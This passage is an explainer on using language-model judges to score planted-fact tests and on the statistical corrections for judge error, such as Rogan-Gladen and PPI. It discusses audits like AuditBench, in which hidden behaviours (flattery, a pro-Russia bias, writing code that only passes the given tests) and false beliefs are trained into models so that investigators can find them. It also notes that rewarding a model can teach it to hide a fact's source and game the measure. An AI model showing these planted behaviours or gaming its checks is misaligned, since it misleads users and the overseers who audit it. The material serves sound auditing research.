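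The measure of equal quality is rough. The two scoring models' scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point limit for equal quality, so some of the apparent bias could reflect real differences in quality. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by having the most biased judges choose the better answer on each of five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and taking the majority choice. Only 2% of the requests were question-answering tasks, and the judges had no reference answers.

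The judging task in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) is closer to a planted-fact test. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared short answers with a reference, and two people labelled 400 of them, half written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and half by GPT-4o. The judge agreed with people equally well on both halves, with a kappa of 0.95 for each, so Chauhan and colleagues see no evidence of self-preference.

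A judge could have equal kappas on its own answers and GPT-4o's and still favor its own, if it wrongly accepted some of its own and wrongly rejected some of GPT-4o's. But a kappa of 0.95 allows only about five errors in each set of 200 answers. Even if all five errors on its own answers were wrong acceptances, it would have accepted about 5% of the roughly 100 wrong answers in that set.

Grading against a fixed reference probably leaves less room for self-preference because the judge doesn't have to decide which answer is better. If its own answer and another model's both give the correct fact, "a patent", both should pass, even if the judge favors its own style. Self-preference could still affect how it grades vague answers, which leave more room for interpretation. A judge and a tested model from the same company may also have learned the same false claim, in which case the judge could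 accept a wrong answer that repeats it.

The overlap is more direct in *BLUEX v2*, where Sabiá-4 wrote the marking points, marked the answers, and was one of the 21 tested models, scoring 8.60 out of 10. In their human check, Santos and colleagues found no sign that it favoured any of the five model families, but the check covered only about 40 decisions per model. The simplest precaution is to use a judge whose company has no model in the test. If that isn't possible, a judge from another company can re-mark a sample of the answers.

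### Panels of judges

Some testers use several judges and take a majority vote. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, partly because a single judge might favour models from its own family and partly to save money. It compared the panel with human experts using a "winning rate", the share of experts the judge could replace. The panel scored 1.0, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each scored 0.67 alone. If there were three experts, as 0.67 suggests, the panel could replace just one more expert than either single judge.

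Voting helps only with some kinds of error. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and, as in the LoCoMo audit, 11% of answers with a specific error and 63% of vague wrong answers. If three such judges make their errors independently, the results are as follows.

| Answers accepted | One judge | Majority of three | Only if all three accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 99% | 86% |
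| Specific error | 11% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Vague | 63% | 69% | 25% |

The majority vote makes the panel more lenient towards vague answers, because each judge accepts them more than half the time. Requiring all three judges to accept solves most of that problem but rejects 14% of correct answers. *Beyond Consensus* tried a minority veto, a less strict rule in which a few rejections are enough to reject an answer. It did better than a plain vote, but the judges' shared leniency still limited it.

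Even the improvement on specific errors is smaller if the judges tend to make the same errors. This is a particular risk with judges from a single model family, which may have picked up the same habits in training. Choosing judges from different companies should help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. In the study of video claims, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed more than 96% of the time, partly because most claims were supported.

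Judges from different companies can also differ greatly in strictness. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges decided whether answers met the same individual requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 63.5%, GPT-5.4 accepted 53.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 41.7%. A majority vote reduces the influence of the strictest and most lenient judges, but the middle judge isn't necessarily the most accurate. A tester who can afford only a limited number of human labels should get them for the answers on which the judges disagree and for a random sample of the rest, because a vote can't reveal an error that all the judges share.

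## How does judging work when the fact was planted by training?

Researchers can also plant a fact in the model itself by training it until it treats a false claim as true or has a hidden habit, such as flattering every user. They then check whether the claim or habit shows in its output. They often do this to test methods of auditing, the search for behaviours that a model's developers did not intend. An investigator, usually another language model, questions the trained model without being told what was planted, and reports what it finds. The researchers give the judge the planted claim or habit, and the judge decides whether the report contains it.

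When a fact is planted by training, the reference is often a description of a behaviour, which is harder to match than a short answer such as "a patent". One model was trained to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and to treat everyone else normally. If an investigator reports that the model is too positive without saying who receives the positive feedback, the tester has to decide whether the report counts as a match.

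### The AuditBench judge

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for tests of this kind in *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, using a different training method for each of the four. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is becoming much more peppy as a conversation goes on.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with the trained model and in some runs has extra tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must reduce its findings to at most ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reads the whole list alongside a description of the planted behaviour and returns a single 1 or 0. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool.

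Under the prompt, the judge may accept only a finding that "strongly implies" the planted behaviour; vague or general observations are not enough. This is much stricter than the LoCoMo prompt's "same topic" rule. The judge must also give a short reason and quote the matching guess, so a person can check an acceptance by reading that one guess but has to read all ten to check a rejection.

The investigator's instructions are stricter than the judge's. The investigator is told that a guess earns credit only if it names both the behaviour and its trigger, whereas the judge's prompt specifies the "core behavioral pattern or constraint" and does not mention triggers. For the Anthropic behaviour, the guess "The model is unusually positive towards AI researchers" could pass or fail, depending on what the judge treats as the core.

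A correct finding can also score 0. Because of a mistake in the training data, some early versions of the models added invented user messages to the end of their replies. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, then retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. An investigator who reported this fault would have been right, but the judge should still have returned 0 because nobody had planted it on purpose.

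### What ten guesses do to the score

The judge gives one verdict on the whole list, so one wrong acceptance is enough for a success. Suppose the judge had a 2% chance of accepting any wrong guess, and its errors on different guesses were independent. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance in ten would be

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ = 0.183

An investigator that never found anything would then succeed in about 18% of runs. The result depends heavily on the error rate for a single guess.

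| Chance of accepting one wrong guess | Chance of accepting a list of ten wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 18% |
| 5% | 40% |

Sheshadri and colleagues do not report the judge's error rate for single guesses, so these figures only show how errors add up. The figures also assume that guesses are independent, which is a simplification. Ten unrelated ideas carry more risk of error than ten versions of one idea, which carry little more than a single guess. AuditBench's instructions favour unrelated ideas because the investigator should give distinct candidates, close to the limit of ten if the evidence supports that many, and keep the less certain ones.

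A list can match by luck even if the judge makes no mistakes, because several of the 14 behaviours are familiar chatbot faults. For every model, an investigator could submit the same list, including flattery, agreeing with mistaken users, self-promotion, encouraging emotional attachment, and cheating on impossible programming problems. It would match five of the 14 behaviours, or 36% of the models, without asking any questions, which is the same score the real investigator got with chat alone.

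The real investigator clearly did more than this. It found the animal-welfare behaviour, which few people would guess, in 60 of 64 runs. It found agreement with mistaken users, an obvious candidate for a fixed list, in only 17 of 64. But Sheshadri and colleagues also report that it reliably identified flattery, emotional attachment and self-promotion through chat alone, which they attribute to these behaviours appearing in ordinary replies. That is plausible, but an investigator might also list these behaviours for a model that doesn't have them. If the real investigator found all three nearly every time, they account for about 21 of its 35.5 percentage points.

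An investigator that had learned about AuditBench during its own training could do even better. It would succeed on 71% of the models by naming any ten of the 14 behaviours. Haiku 4.5 is older than the benchmark, but testers using a newer investigator should consider this possibility.

### Checking guesses against behaviours that nobody planted

A tester can measure these chance matches by also scoring each list against the other 13 behaviours. This takes 11,648 extra judge calls for each set of tools but no new investigations. The useful comparison is between acceptance rates for the same behaviour in models trained to have it and models that were not. Suppose the judge finds flattery in 95% of the lists for the four flattery models and in 60% of the lists for the other 52. Most of the apparent success on flattery would then not come from the training. If the second figure were 2%, the 95%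 would be convincing.

Some matches in this check would be accurate observations, because an ordinary chatbot may well flatter its users. They still belong in the comparison because the tester wants to know whether the investigator found what the training added. AuditBench doesn't report such a check.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained fresh copies of Llama on the everyday answers of AuditBench models. They found that the copies described the hidden behaviours more readily than the originals did. As a control, they trained one copy on the answers of a model with nothing planted. A judge then checked that copy's answers to questions about itself against each of the 14 behaviours.

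For 12 of the behaviours, the judge found a mention in at most 1.5% of the answers, even at the worst of 35 stages of training. For emotional attachment and self-promotion, the figure was 16.5%, compared with 100% and 97% for the copies trained on models that had those behaviours. The system prompt insisted that the model had a special goal, so a model with nothing planted often made up a goal about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer, which partly matches those two behaviours.

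The percentages come from a model's statements about itself, so they are not error rates for AuditBench's lists of guesses. They do show that chance matches can cluster on a few behaviours, so a tester should report this check separately for each behaviour.

### Judging mentions and clues

AuditBench uses separate judges for other questions about the planted behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does all three jobs in the table.

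| What the judge reads | What it decides |
|---|---|
| The investigator's list of guesses | Does any guess capture the planted behaviour? |
| An answer from the trained model | Does the model mention or discuss the behaviour, beyond just displaying it? |
| The output of an auditing tool | Would this help an investigator who doesn't know the behaviour to discover it? |

"Your question shows real insight" displays the planted flattery behaviour, while "I am designed to compliment users" mentions it. A judge checking for mentions should answer yes only to the second. But the judge's prompt, read literally, also covers denials, because "I have no preference for Russia" refers to a planted preference for Russia. Sheshadri and colleagues want to count confessions, so the prompt should exclude denials.

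The judge of clues has a lower standard than the judge of guesses. It accepts a tool's output that points towards the right subject if further questions would probably uncover the behaviour. For the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, a clue about AI governance could pass even if it doesn't indicate which side the model takes. Its prompt requires it to reject generic clues and any that a busy investigator would overlook.

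Someone who already knows the answer has difficulty judging what others would overlook. One tool, applied to the model that cheats on impossible programming problems, produced a phrase about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The phrase is a strong hint to a reader who knows about the cheating, but investigators who saw it asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that investigators make poor use of good clues, but a judge that knows the answer may also overrate clues.

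The other test of the tools avoids this problem. Haiku 4.5 reads a tool's output without knowing the behaviour and makes ten guesses about what it is, and the judge of guesses marks them. This shows whether the clue leads Haiku to the right answer, but allowing ten guesses brings back the risk that one matches by chance.

Sheshadri and colleagues print the prompts for all three judges but report no comparison with human labels. The best available evidence is for the judge of mentions, because Prasanna and colleagues used nearly the same prompt with the same model and looked at its decisions. They generally agreed with the judge but found it too strict on one behaviour and too lenient on another. They don't say how many decisions they read or how many they disputed.

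The judge was strict about the positive feedback for Anthropic researchers. The copies often admitted to being positive towards AI safety researchers in general, but the judge mostly accepted only answers that named Anthropic. The judge was lenient about the cheating on programming problems, where the planted behaviour is to write code that works only for the given test cases and present it as a complete solution. It accepted one answer in which the model claims to give confident, complete solutions even to unsolved problems but never mentions test cases. Errors like these partly cancel out, so an average over all 14 behaviours can hide them.

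The same study checked another judge without using human labels. This judge looked for displays of each behaviour in single replies. One behaviour was becoming peppier over a conversation, which a single reply can't show, so the judge was wrong whenever it accepted a reply as showing it. It accepted a few, mostly replies that were extremely peppy from the start.

### Exact, partial, wrong or none

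Prasanna and colleagues also tested whether an investigator could identify the behaviour from a few of a model's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read between one and 50 answers and either wrote one description of the hidden behaviour or concluded there was none. Allowing only one description avoids the problem of ten guesses. A second instance of Sonnet 4.5, which had been given the correct answer, assigned the description one of four grades. The table illustrates the grades for a model that cares about animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals.

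| Grade | Example of a description | What the grade establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | It withholds information that could help someone hurt an animal. | The investigator identified the specific behaviour. |
| Partial | It promotes animal welfare. | The investigator found the subject but not what the model does. |
| Wrong | It flatters users. | The investigator reported a different behaviour. |
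| None | It is an ordinary assistant. | The investigator reported no hidden behaviour. |

The judge gives "none" whenever the investigator concludes that nothing was planted, and the researchers check afterwards whether this is correct. This separates an investigator that missed the behaviour from one that reported a different one, whereas a 0 from AuditBench's judge could mean either. If nothing was planted, any behaviour the investigator reports counts as wrong.

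That lets researchers measure false alarms. When the system prompt stated emphatically that the model had a goal, the investigator read 50 answers from untrained Llama and correctly concluded "none" only 8% of the time. With two milder prompts, it did so about half the time. AuditBench can't measure this, because its investigator is told that every model has a planted behaviour.

Whether partial grades count can change which group of models seems easier to audit. Under the insistent prompt, the investigator's description was exact or partial for 78% of three-answer samples from the copies and 38% of those from the original AuditBench models. With 20 answers, the copies still led by 87% to 80%. But when only exact descriptions counted, the original models led by 62% to 49% with 50 answers. The copies revealed the subject sooner, but the originals eventually revealed more detail. A single score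 that gives half a point for "partial" would obscure this difference.

AuditBench's judge must score every partial match as 1 or 0. "It promotes animal welfare" captures half of the planted description, and the prompt doesn't specify whether that half is the core. So some of the 60 successes on animal welfare may be descriptions that Prasanna and colleagues would have graded as partial.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave partial credit on a five-point scale. They told the judge, GPT-5-mini, the purpose of the training and gave it a separate marking guide for each type of trained model. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. The investigator reported that its training concerned technical cooking instruction with scientific terminology, and the judge gave this report a 3. The report identifies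 the right subject, but the published excerpt contains none of the false facts.

A tester checking whether the report contains the planted fact would count that 3 as a no. The difference also matters for the study's main result. Compared with an investigator limited to chat, one with access to the model's internal activity was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

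### False facts taught through documents

Researchers can plant a false fact by having a language model write thousands of documents that treat it as true, such as news stories and textbook passages, and then training the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts this way, usually with 40,000 documents for each. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

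The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, receives a question, the model's answer and two descriptions of the subject, one planted and one true. It picks the description that the answer fits better. The prompt calls the descriptions Phenomenon 1 and Phenomenon 2, which probably reduces any bias toward the true one. GPT-4o showed such a bias when it had to grade answers against false references.

Each description is several paragraphs long. The planted account of cake baking recommends frozen butter, vinegar and boiling water as well as baking at 450°F. An answer that uses 450°F but ordinary butter could still fit the planted version better overall. A tester who cares about one detail, such as the butter, needs a separate verdict on it.

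When an answer doesn't clearly fit either version, Slocum and colleagues discard it. The score is therefore

score = answers that fit the planted version ÷ answers that fit either version

Discarding answers can reverse a comparison. Take two imaginary models that each answer 100 questions.

| | Fits planted version | Fits true version | Unclear | Score | Share of all answers that fit planted version |
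|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% | 40% |
| Model B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 67% | 60% |

Model A has the higher score, although Model B gives the planted version more often. Leaving out unclear answers makes sense for measuring which version a model gives more often when its answer is clear, but less sense for measuring how often the planted fact appears across all answers. Reporting the number of discarded answers lets readers calculate both.

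Refusals have the same effect. Some of the planted facts were about events after the model's training data ended, such as the claim that an uprising against Syria's President Assad in December 2024 had failed. The trained models declined to answer 20% of direct questions about these events, and the original model declined 50%. Slocum and colleagues report scores only for the questions the models answered. If both had scored 90% on those questions, the planted version would have appeared in 72% of the trained models' replies and 45% of the original's.

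The original model's answers often matched the planted version of these events, because the true events were surprising and the false versions sounded more likely. A high score after training is therefore weak evidence that the training worked unless the original model's score is much lower.

Slocum and colleagues also use the term "false fact alignment" for a measure that uses no judge. They train a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. They then show the model the same question twice, once with the planted answer and once with the true one. In their main version, the planted fact counts as believed only if the classifier labels the planted answer true and the true answer false. When they used chat-style statements instead of multiple-choice questions, the original model also scored high, so they suspect the classifier works less well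 on those statements. Readers therefore need to know whether a false-fact score came from a judge reading answers or a classifier reading the model's activity.

### Mentioning, asserting and acting on a fact

A model can mention the planted fact without accepting it. Slocum and colleagues taught one model the false law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square. The model used this law to solve physics problems. But when they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, its critique mentioned the law and argued that it was false.

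A model can also act on a fact without stating it. Slocum and colleagues asked models for practical work where the fact would matter, such as code for a smart oven, and for rough estimates that depend on it indirectly, such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The table lists these cases separately for the baking temperature.

| Output | Mentions the fact | Asserts it | Acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
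| "Some people recommend 450°F for cakes, but that is too hot." | Yes | No | No |
| "Cakes bake best at 450°F." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "According to the facts provided, cakes bake best at 450°F." | Yes | Only on the prompt's authority | No |
| Oven code that sets the cake programme to 450°F | Only as a setting | No | Yes |

A judge that looks for mentions accepts the warning that 450°F is too hot, and a judge that looks for assertions rejects the oven code, so a tester should decide which rows count before writing the judge's prompt. Actions are harder to judge than statements because the judge has to infer what the model assumed. A maintenance budget may be compatible with both temperatures, so indirect tasks probably produce more discarded answers than direct questions. If they do, scores on the two kinds of task are not directly comparable.

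In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed a false fact in a marked field of the prompt and wanted the model to treat the fact as something it already knew. Their judge decides whether the output follows the fact and whether it names the prompt as the source. The belief rate is the share of outputs that follow the fact without naming the prompt as the source. An answer that cites "the facts provided" therefore counts as a failure, although it would pass an ordinary needle test, where the tester wants the model to use its prompt.

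The judge reads the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. A confident answer of 450°F still fails if the model attributes the temperature to the prompt in its reasoning. Wangsajaya and colleagues instead told their judge to consider only the final answer.

On simple questions, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, Qwen3-8B. It rose to 65% after training on documents about 100 other false facts and to 86% after training on documents about 10,000. On the study's more demanding tasks, the original model's belief rate was close to zero because it nearly always cited the prompt when it went along with the planted fact. A judge that only checked whether the fact was present would have accepted those answers, so the 9% does not mean that the original model usually ignored the fact.

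Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model further, rewarding it when a judge found that it acted on the fact and never named the prompt as its source. The belief rate rose on several tests, but a model can earn this reward by leaving out the source, whether or not it believes the fact. Sutradhar and Roger warn that training on the measure makes it harder to trust, so they also examined the model's internal activity for words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were about as rare for a planted false fact as for a true one.

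## How do judge errors distort the score, and how can it be corrected?

If a tester knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can calculate how far the judged score is from the true score, then reverse the calculation to get a corrected score. The algebra is easy, but measuring the error rates takes work, and the tester has to measure them on answers that resemble the ones in the test.

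### From true recall to judged score

True recall is the share of answers that really contain the planted fact. The judge accepts some of those answers (its sensitivity is the share it accepts) and wrongly accepts some of the others. On average,

judged score = sensitivity × recall + (1 − specificity) × (1 − recall)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee et al.) uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

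| True recall | Correct acceptances | Wrong acceptances | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 45% |
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 60% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 3% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

A model that never finds the needle still gets 30%, and a perfect model gets only 90%. The judge flatters weak models because they give it many wrong answers to accept by mistake. It marks down strong models because they give it many right answers to reject by mistake. The errors cancel out at 75%, and in general at

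crossing point = (1 − specificity) ÷ [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

This expression is the same as the leniency measure L from Thakur and colleagues, so a judge overstates scores below its L and understates scores above it. Among the judges that checked claims about videos, Grok 4.1 Fast had an L of 0.74 and would overstate any recall below 74%. GPT-5.2 had an L of 0.19 and would understate any recall above 19%.

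The errors also shrink the differences between scores. In the table, a 100-point range in recall becomes a 60-point range in judged score, so two models 10 points apart in recall appear only 6 points apart. The judged difference equals the true difference times (sensitivity + specificity − 1), a factor statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses.

### Most reported failures can be the judge's

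Suppose a strong model has a true recall of 99%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.90. Out of 10,000 answers, 9,900 contain the fact, and the judge wrongly rejects 297 of them. It correctly rejects 90 of the other 100 and wrongly accepts 10. The judged score is 96.1%, close to the true recall, but 297 of the 387 answers marked as failures (77%) contain the fact.

In a grid of 1,225 answers, the same rates produce about 47 failures, of which only 11 are real. Any pattern in those 47 cells will mostly reflect which answers the judge misgrades. For example, if the tested model paraphrases more when the needle is deep in the text, the heatmap could show a weakness at that depth that the model doesn't have.

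Perfect specificity would change the judged score here by only 0.1 points. Raising the sensitivity from 0.97 to 0.99 would lift the score to 98.1%.

The same thing happens when companies use judges to look for rare faults in a product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the judges that monitor MagicSchool's AI tools for schools. At first, only 0.6% of the outputs they flagged were real failures. The team raised this to 49% by softening the criteria, choosing a suitable judge model for each check, and flagging an output only if repeated runs of the judge all failed it. The judges still caught every egregious failure that the team had made up to test them, but this test can't show whether subtler failures now get through.

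Someone testing for a planted fact can rerun the judge on each rejected answer and keep the rejection only if every run agrees, but this removes only errors that vary between runs.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the formula for recall gives

corrected recall = (judged score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the strong model above, the correction gives (0.9613 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.87 = 0.99, the true recall. It corrects only the total, so the tester still doesn't know which failures are real.

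The correction assumes that the judge does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula divides by zero.

The correction also fails when the judge gives every answer the same verdict. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations where people confirmed 23, and the corrected defect rate was still zero or less. In a needle test, if the judge accepts every answer, the corrected recall is 100% or more, whatever the true recall is. The judge gave full marks to all 625 answers in GPT-4 Turbo's PistachioAI grid, so only a check by people could show whether it contains misses.

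Corrected scores can also be unreliable when they depend on few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, human labellers had found only three items that didn't exist, so the estimate of specificity depended on three labels. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero.

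*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of reviewers' criticisms of scientific papers, with GPT-5.4 judging whether the two criticisms in each pair matched. On 164 pairs with human labels, GPT-5.4 accepted 61 of the 70 that matched and rejected 91 of the 94 that did not. A judge with this specificity accepts about 3% of non-matching pairs, so a judged match rate of 3% would correct to about zero. But the 3% comes from only three errors, and the judge's true false-positive rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 9%, which makes it hard to estimate how often matches occur when they are rare. Kim and colleagues also note that they did not test whether the error rates hold when people wrote both criticisms.

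### The confidence interval

The corrected score is uncertain for two reasons. The test contains a limited number of answers, and the tester has estimated the judge's error rates from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues combine both in one interval. Leaving out some small adjustments, its standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + r² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the judged score on n test answers, r is the corrected recall, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. The calibration set has m₁ answers that contain the fact and m₀ that lack it. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of r. The full version adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate each error rate. Without them, a judge that made no errors on 20 answers would have an estimated error rate of zero.

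Suppose the judge accepts 1,178 of 1,225 answers. On the calibration set, it accepted 194 of 200 answers with the fact and rejected 90 of 100 without it. Correcting for these error rates gives a recall of 99.0%, with an interval from 96.3% to 100%, so the model may have missed the fact in anywhere from 0 to 45 answers. About 84% of the variance in the corrected recall comes from the estimate of sensitivity, which depends on six wrong rejections. Almost none comes from the estimate of specificity, because so few of the test answers lack the fact.

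The tester can therefore get a narrower interval from the same number of labels by dividing them differently. The best ratio is roughly

m₀ ÷ m₁ = (1 ÷ p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₁)]

In this example, that means about seven answers without the fact for every 100 with it. For Lee and colleagues' judge and a judged score of 30%, it means about four without the fact for every one with it. They suggest labelling a small pilot first, such as ten answers of each kind, to get rough error rates, then using the formula to split the remaining labels between the two kinds. A tester who plans to use the same set for weaker models will need more answers without the fact.

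Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labelled answers are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1 (ten percentage points), assuming a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, a judged score of 30% and an unlimited number of test answers. The corrected recall in that case is exactly zero, and their method cuts off the part of the interval below zero, which makes it much narrower. Even so, their formula gives an interval from 0 to 0.13 with 100 labelled answers that contain the fact and 100 that don't. It takes about 180 of each to get the width below 0.1, so the 200 may be the number of each kind and not the total.

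With the same judge and a judged score of 50%, labeling 100 answers of each kind gives an interval about 0.21 wide. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.90 needs far fewer labels to reach that width, and the same 200 labels give an interval about 0.09 wide.

### When people should mark the test answers instead

People could also mark a random 300 of the 1,225 test answers themselves. If about 99% of those contain the fact, the margin of error is roughly 1 point, compared with about 3 points for the correction, which also used 300 labels, but on calibration answers.

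Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than this, assuming it can mark as many answers as needed. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, it does better when recall is between about 6% and 94%. Strong models' recall on needle tests is often above that range.

When recall is close to 100%, a good plan is to have a person read all 47 of the judge's rejections and a random 250 of its acceptances. If 11 of the rejections are real misses and all 250 acceptances are right, the true recall is probably between 98% and 99%. This review also shows which rejected cells in the heatmap are real misses.

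### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative to Rogan-Gladen is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. People mark a random sample of the test answers, and the tester measures how much the judge overcounts in that sample and subtracts this from the judged score on the rest:

corrected recall = judged score on the rest − (wrong acceptances − wrong rejections) ÷ answers in the sample

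Suppose a test has 2,000 answers and people mark 200 of them. They find the fact in 146, or 73%. The judge accepts 156 of the same 200, or 78%, because it wrongly accepts 14 and wrongly rejects four. Its score is therefore 5 percentage points too high. If it accepts 80% of the other 1,800 answers, prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts those 5 points, giving an estimate of 75% for the true rate.

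The same estimate equals the human figure of 73% plus two points, which is how much higher the judge's score is on the rest than on the sample. Other methods differ only in how much weight they give to that two-point difference.

| Method | Weight | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 73.0% |
| PPI++ | 0.74 | 74.5% |
| PPI | 1 | 75.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.40 | 75.8% |

PPI++, a later version, chooses the weight that makes the estimate as precise as possible. With a poor judge, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. Rogan-Gladen instead uses a weight of 1 ÷ J, which grows as the judge gets worse, further magnifying a difference that could be due to chance.

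Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. They also proved that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be for yes-or-no verdicts. In simulations where sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

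They then tried the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, using about 40 to 50 labels for each pair of models. The 90% intervals had widths of 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, whose widest interval covered nearly every possible score.

These judges were poor, with J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) between 0.14 and 0.46, so the results exaggerate the difference between the Rogan-Gladen and PPI intervals for most planted-fact tests. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.90, a recall of 50% and a tenth of the answers labelled, Chen and colleagues' formulas give a Rogan-Gladen interval only about 12% wider than the PPI interval.

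PPI can make the score less accurate when the labelled answers are not a random sample of the test answers. Suppose the tester builds a calibration set in which half the answers contain the fact, and uses the judge from the near-ceiling example. The judge overcounts by 3.5 points on this set (half of 10% minus half of 3%). Subtracting that from a judged score of 96.1% gives 92.6%, which is further from the true 99% than the uncorrected score. Rogan-Gladen gives 99%, because it requires only that the two error rates be the same in the calibration set and the test. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, where their method was the only one of five to stay unbiased as the share of correct answers in the calibration set changed. PPI++ is therefore better for a random sample of the test answers, and Rogan-Gladen for a calibration set the tester has built.

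### Using one model's error rates for another

The Rogan-Gladen correction lets a tester measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model, which saves a lot of labelling. This works only if those rates are the same for every model's answers.

Suppose a judge accepts 99% of correct answers and, as in the penfieldlabs audit, rejects 89% of specific errors but only 37% of vague wrong answers. Model A always gives a specific wrong answer when it misses the fact, and Model B always gives a vague one.

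| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 60% | 50% |
| Judged score | 63.8% | 81.0% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 60.0% | 79.5% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 60.0% | 50.0% |

The judge ranks the models in the wrong order, and correcting the scores with A's error rates widens B's false lead from 17 points to nearly 20. The tester could not detect this from the interval, because its calculation assumes that A's error rates also apply to B.

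*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered hard exam questions from MMLU-Pro, and two judges marked the answers. Gemma's true accuracy on biology was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates of this lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
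| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction put the wrong model ahead by a wide margin, with an interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. Using separate error rates avoided a confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at three times the true size, and the interval did not contain the true value.

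The judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. If the judge's error rates differ between the calibration set and the new answers, a low J magnifies the resulting error in the score, because the correction divides that error by J. Suppose recall is 50% and the judge's specificity is 5 points lower on the new model's answers than on the calibration set. The corrected score is then about 3 points too high if J is 0.9 and 12.5 points too high if J is 0.2.

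Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. A clear difference means that the models should not share error rates, but finding no clear difference is weaker evidence that they can. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when the models were almost equal.

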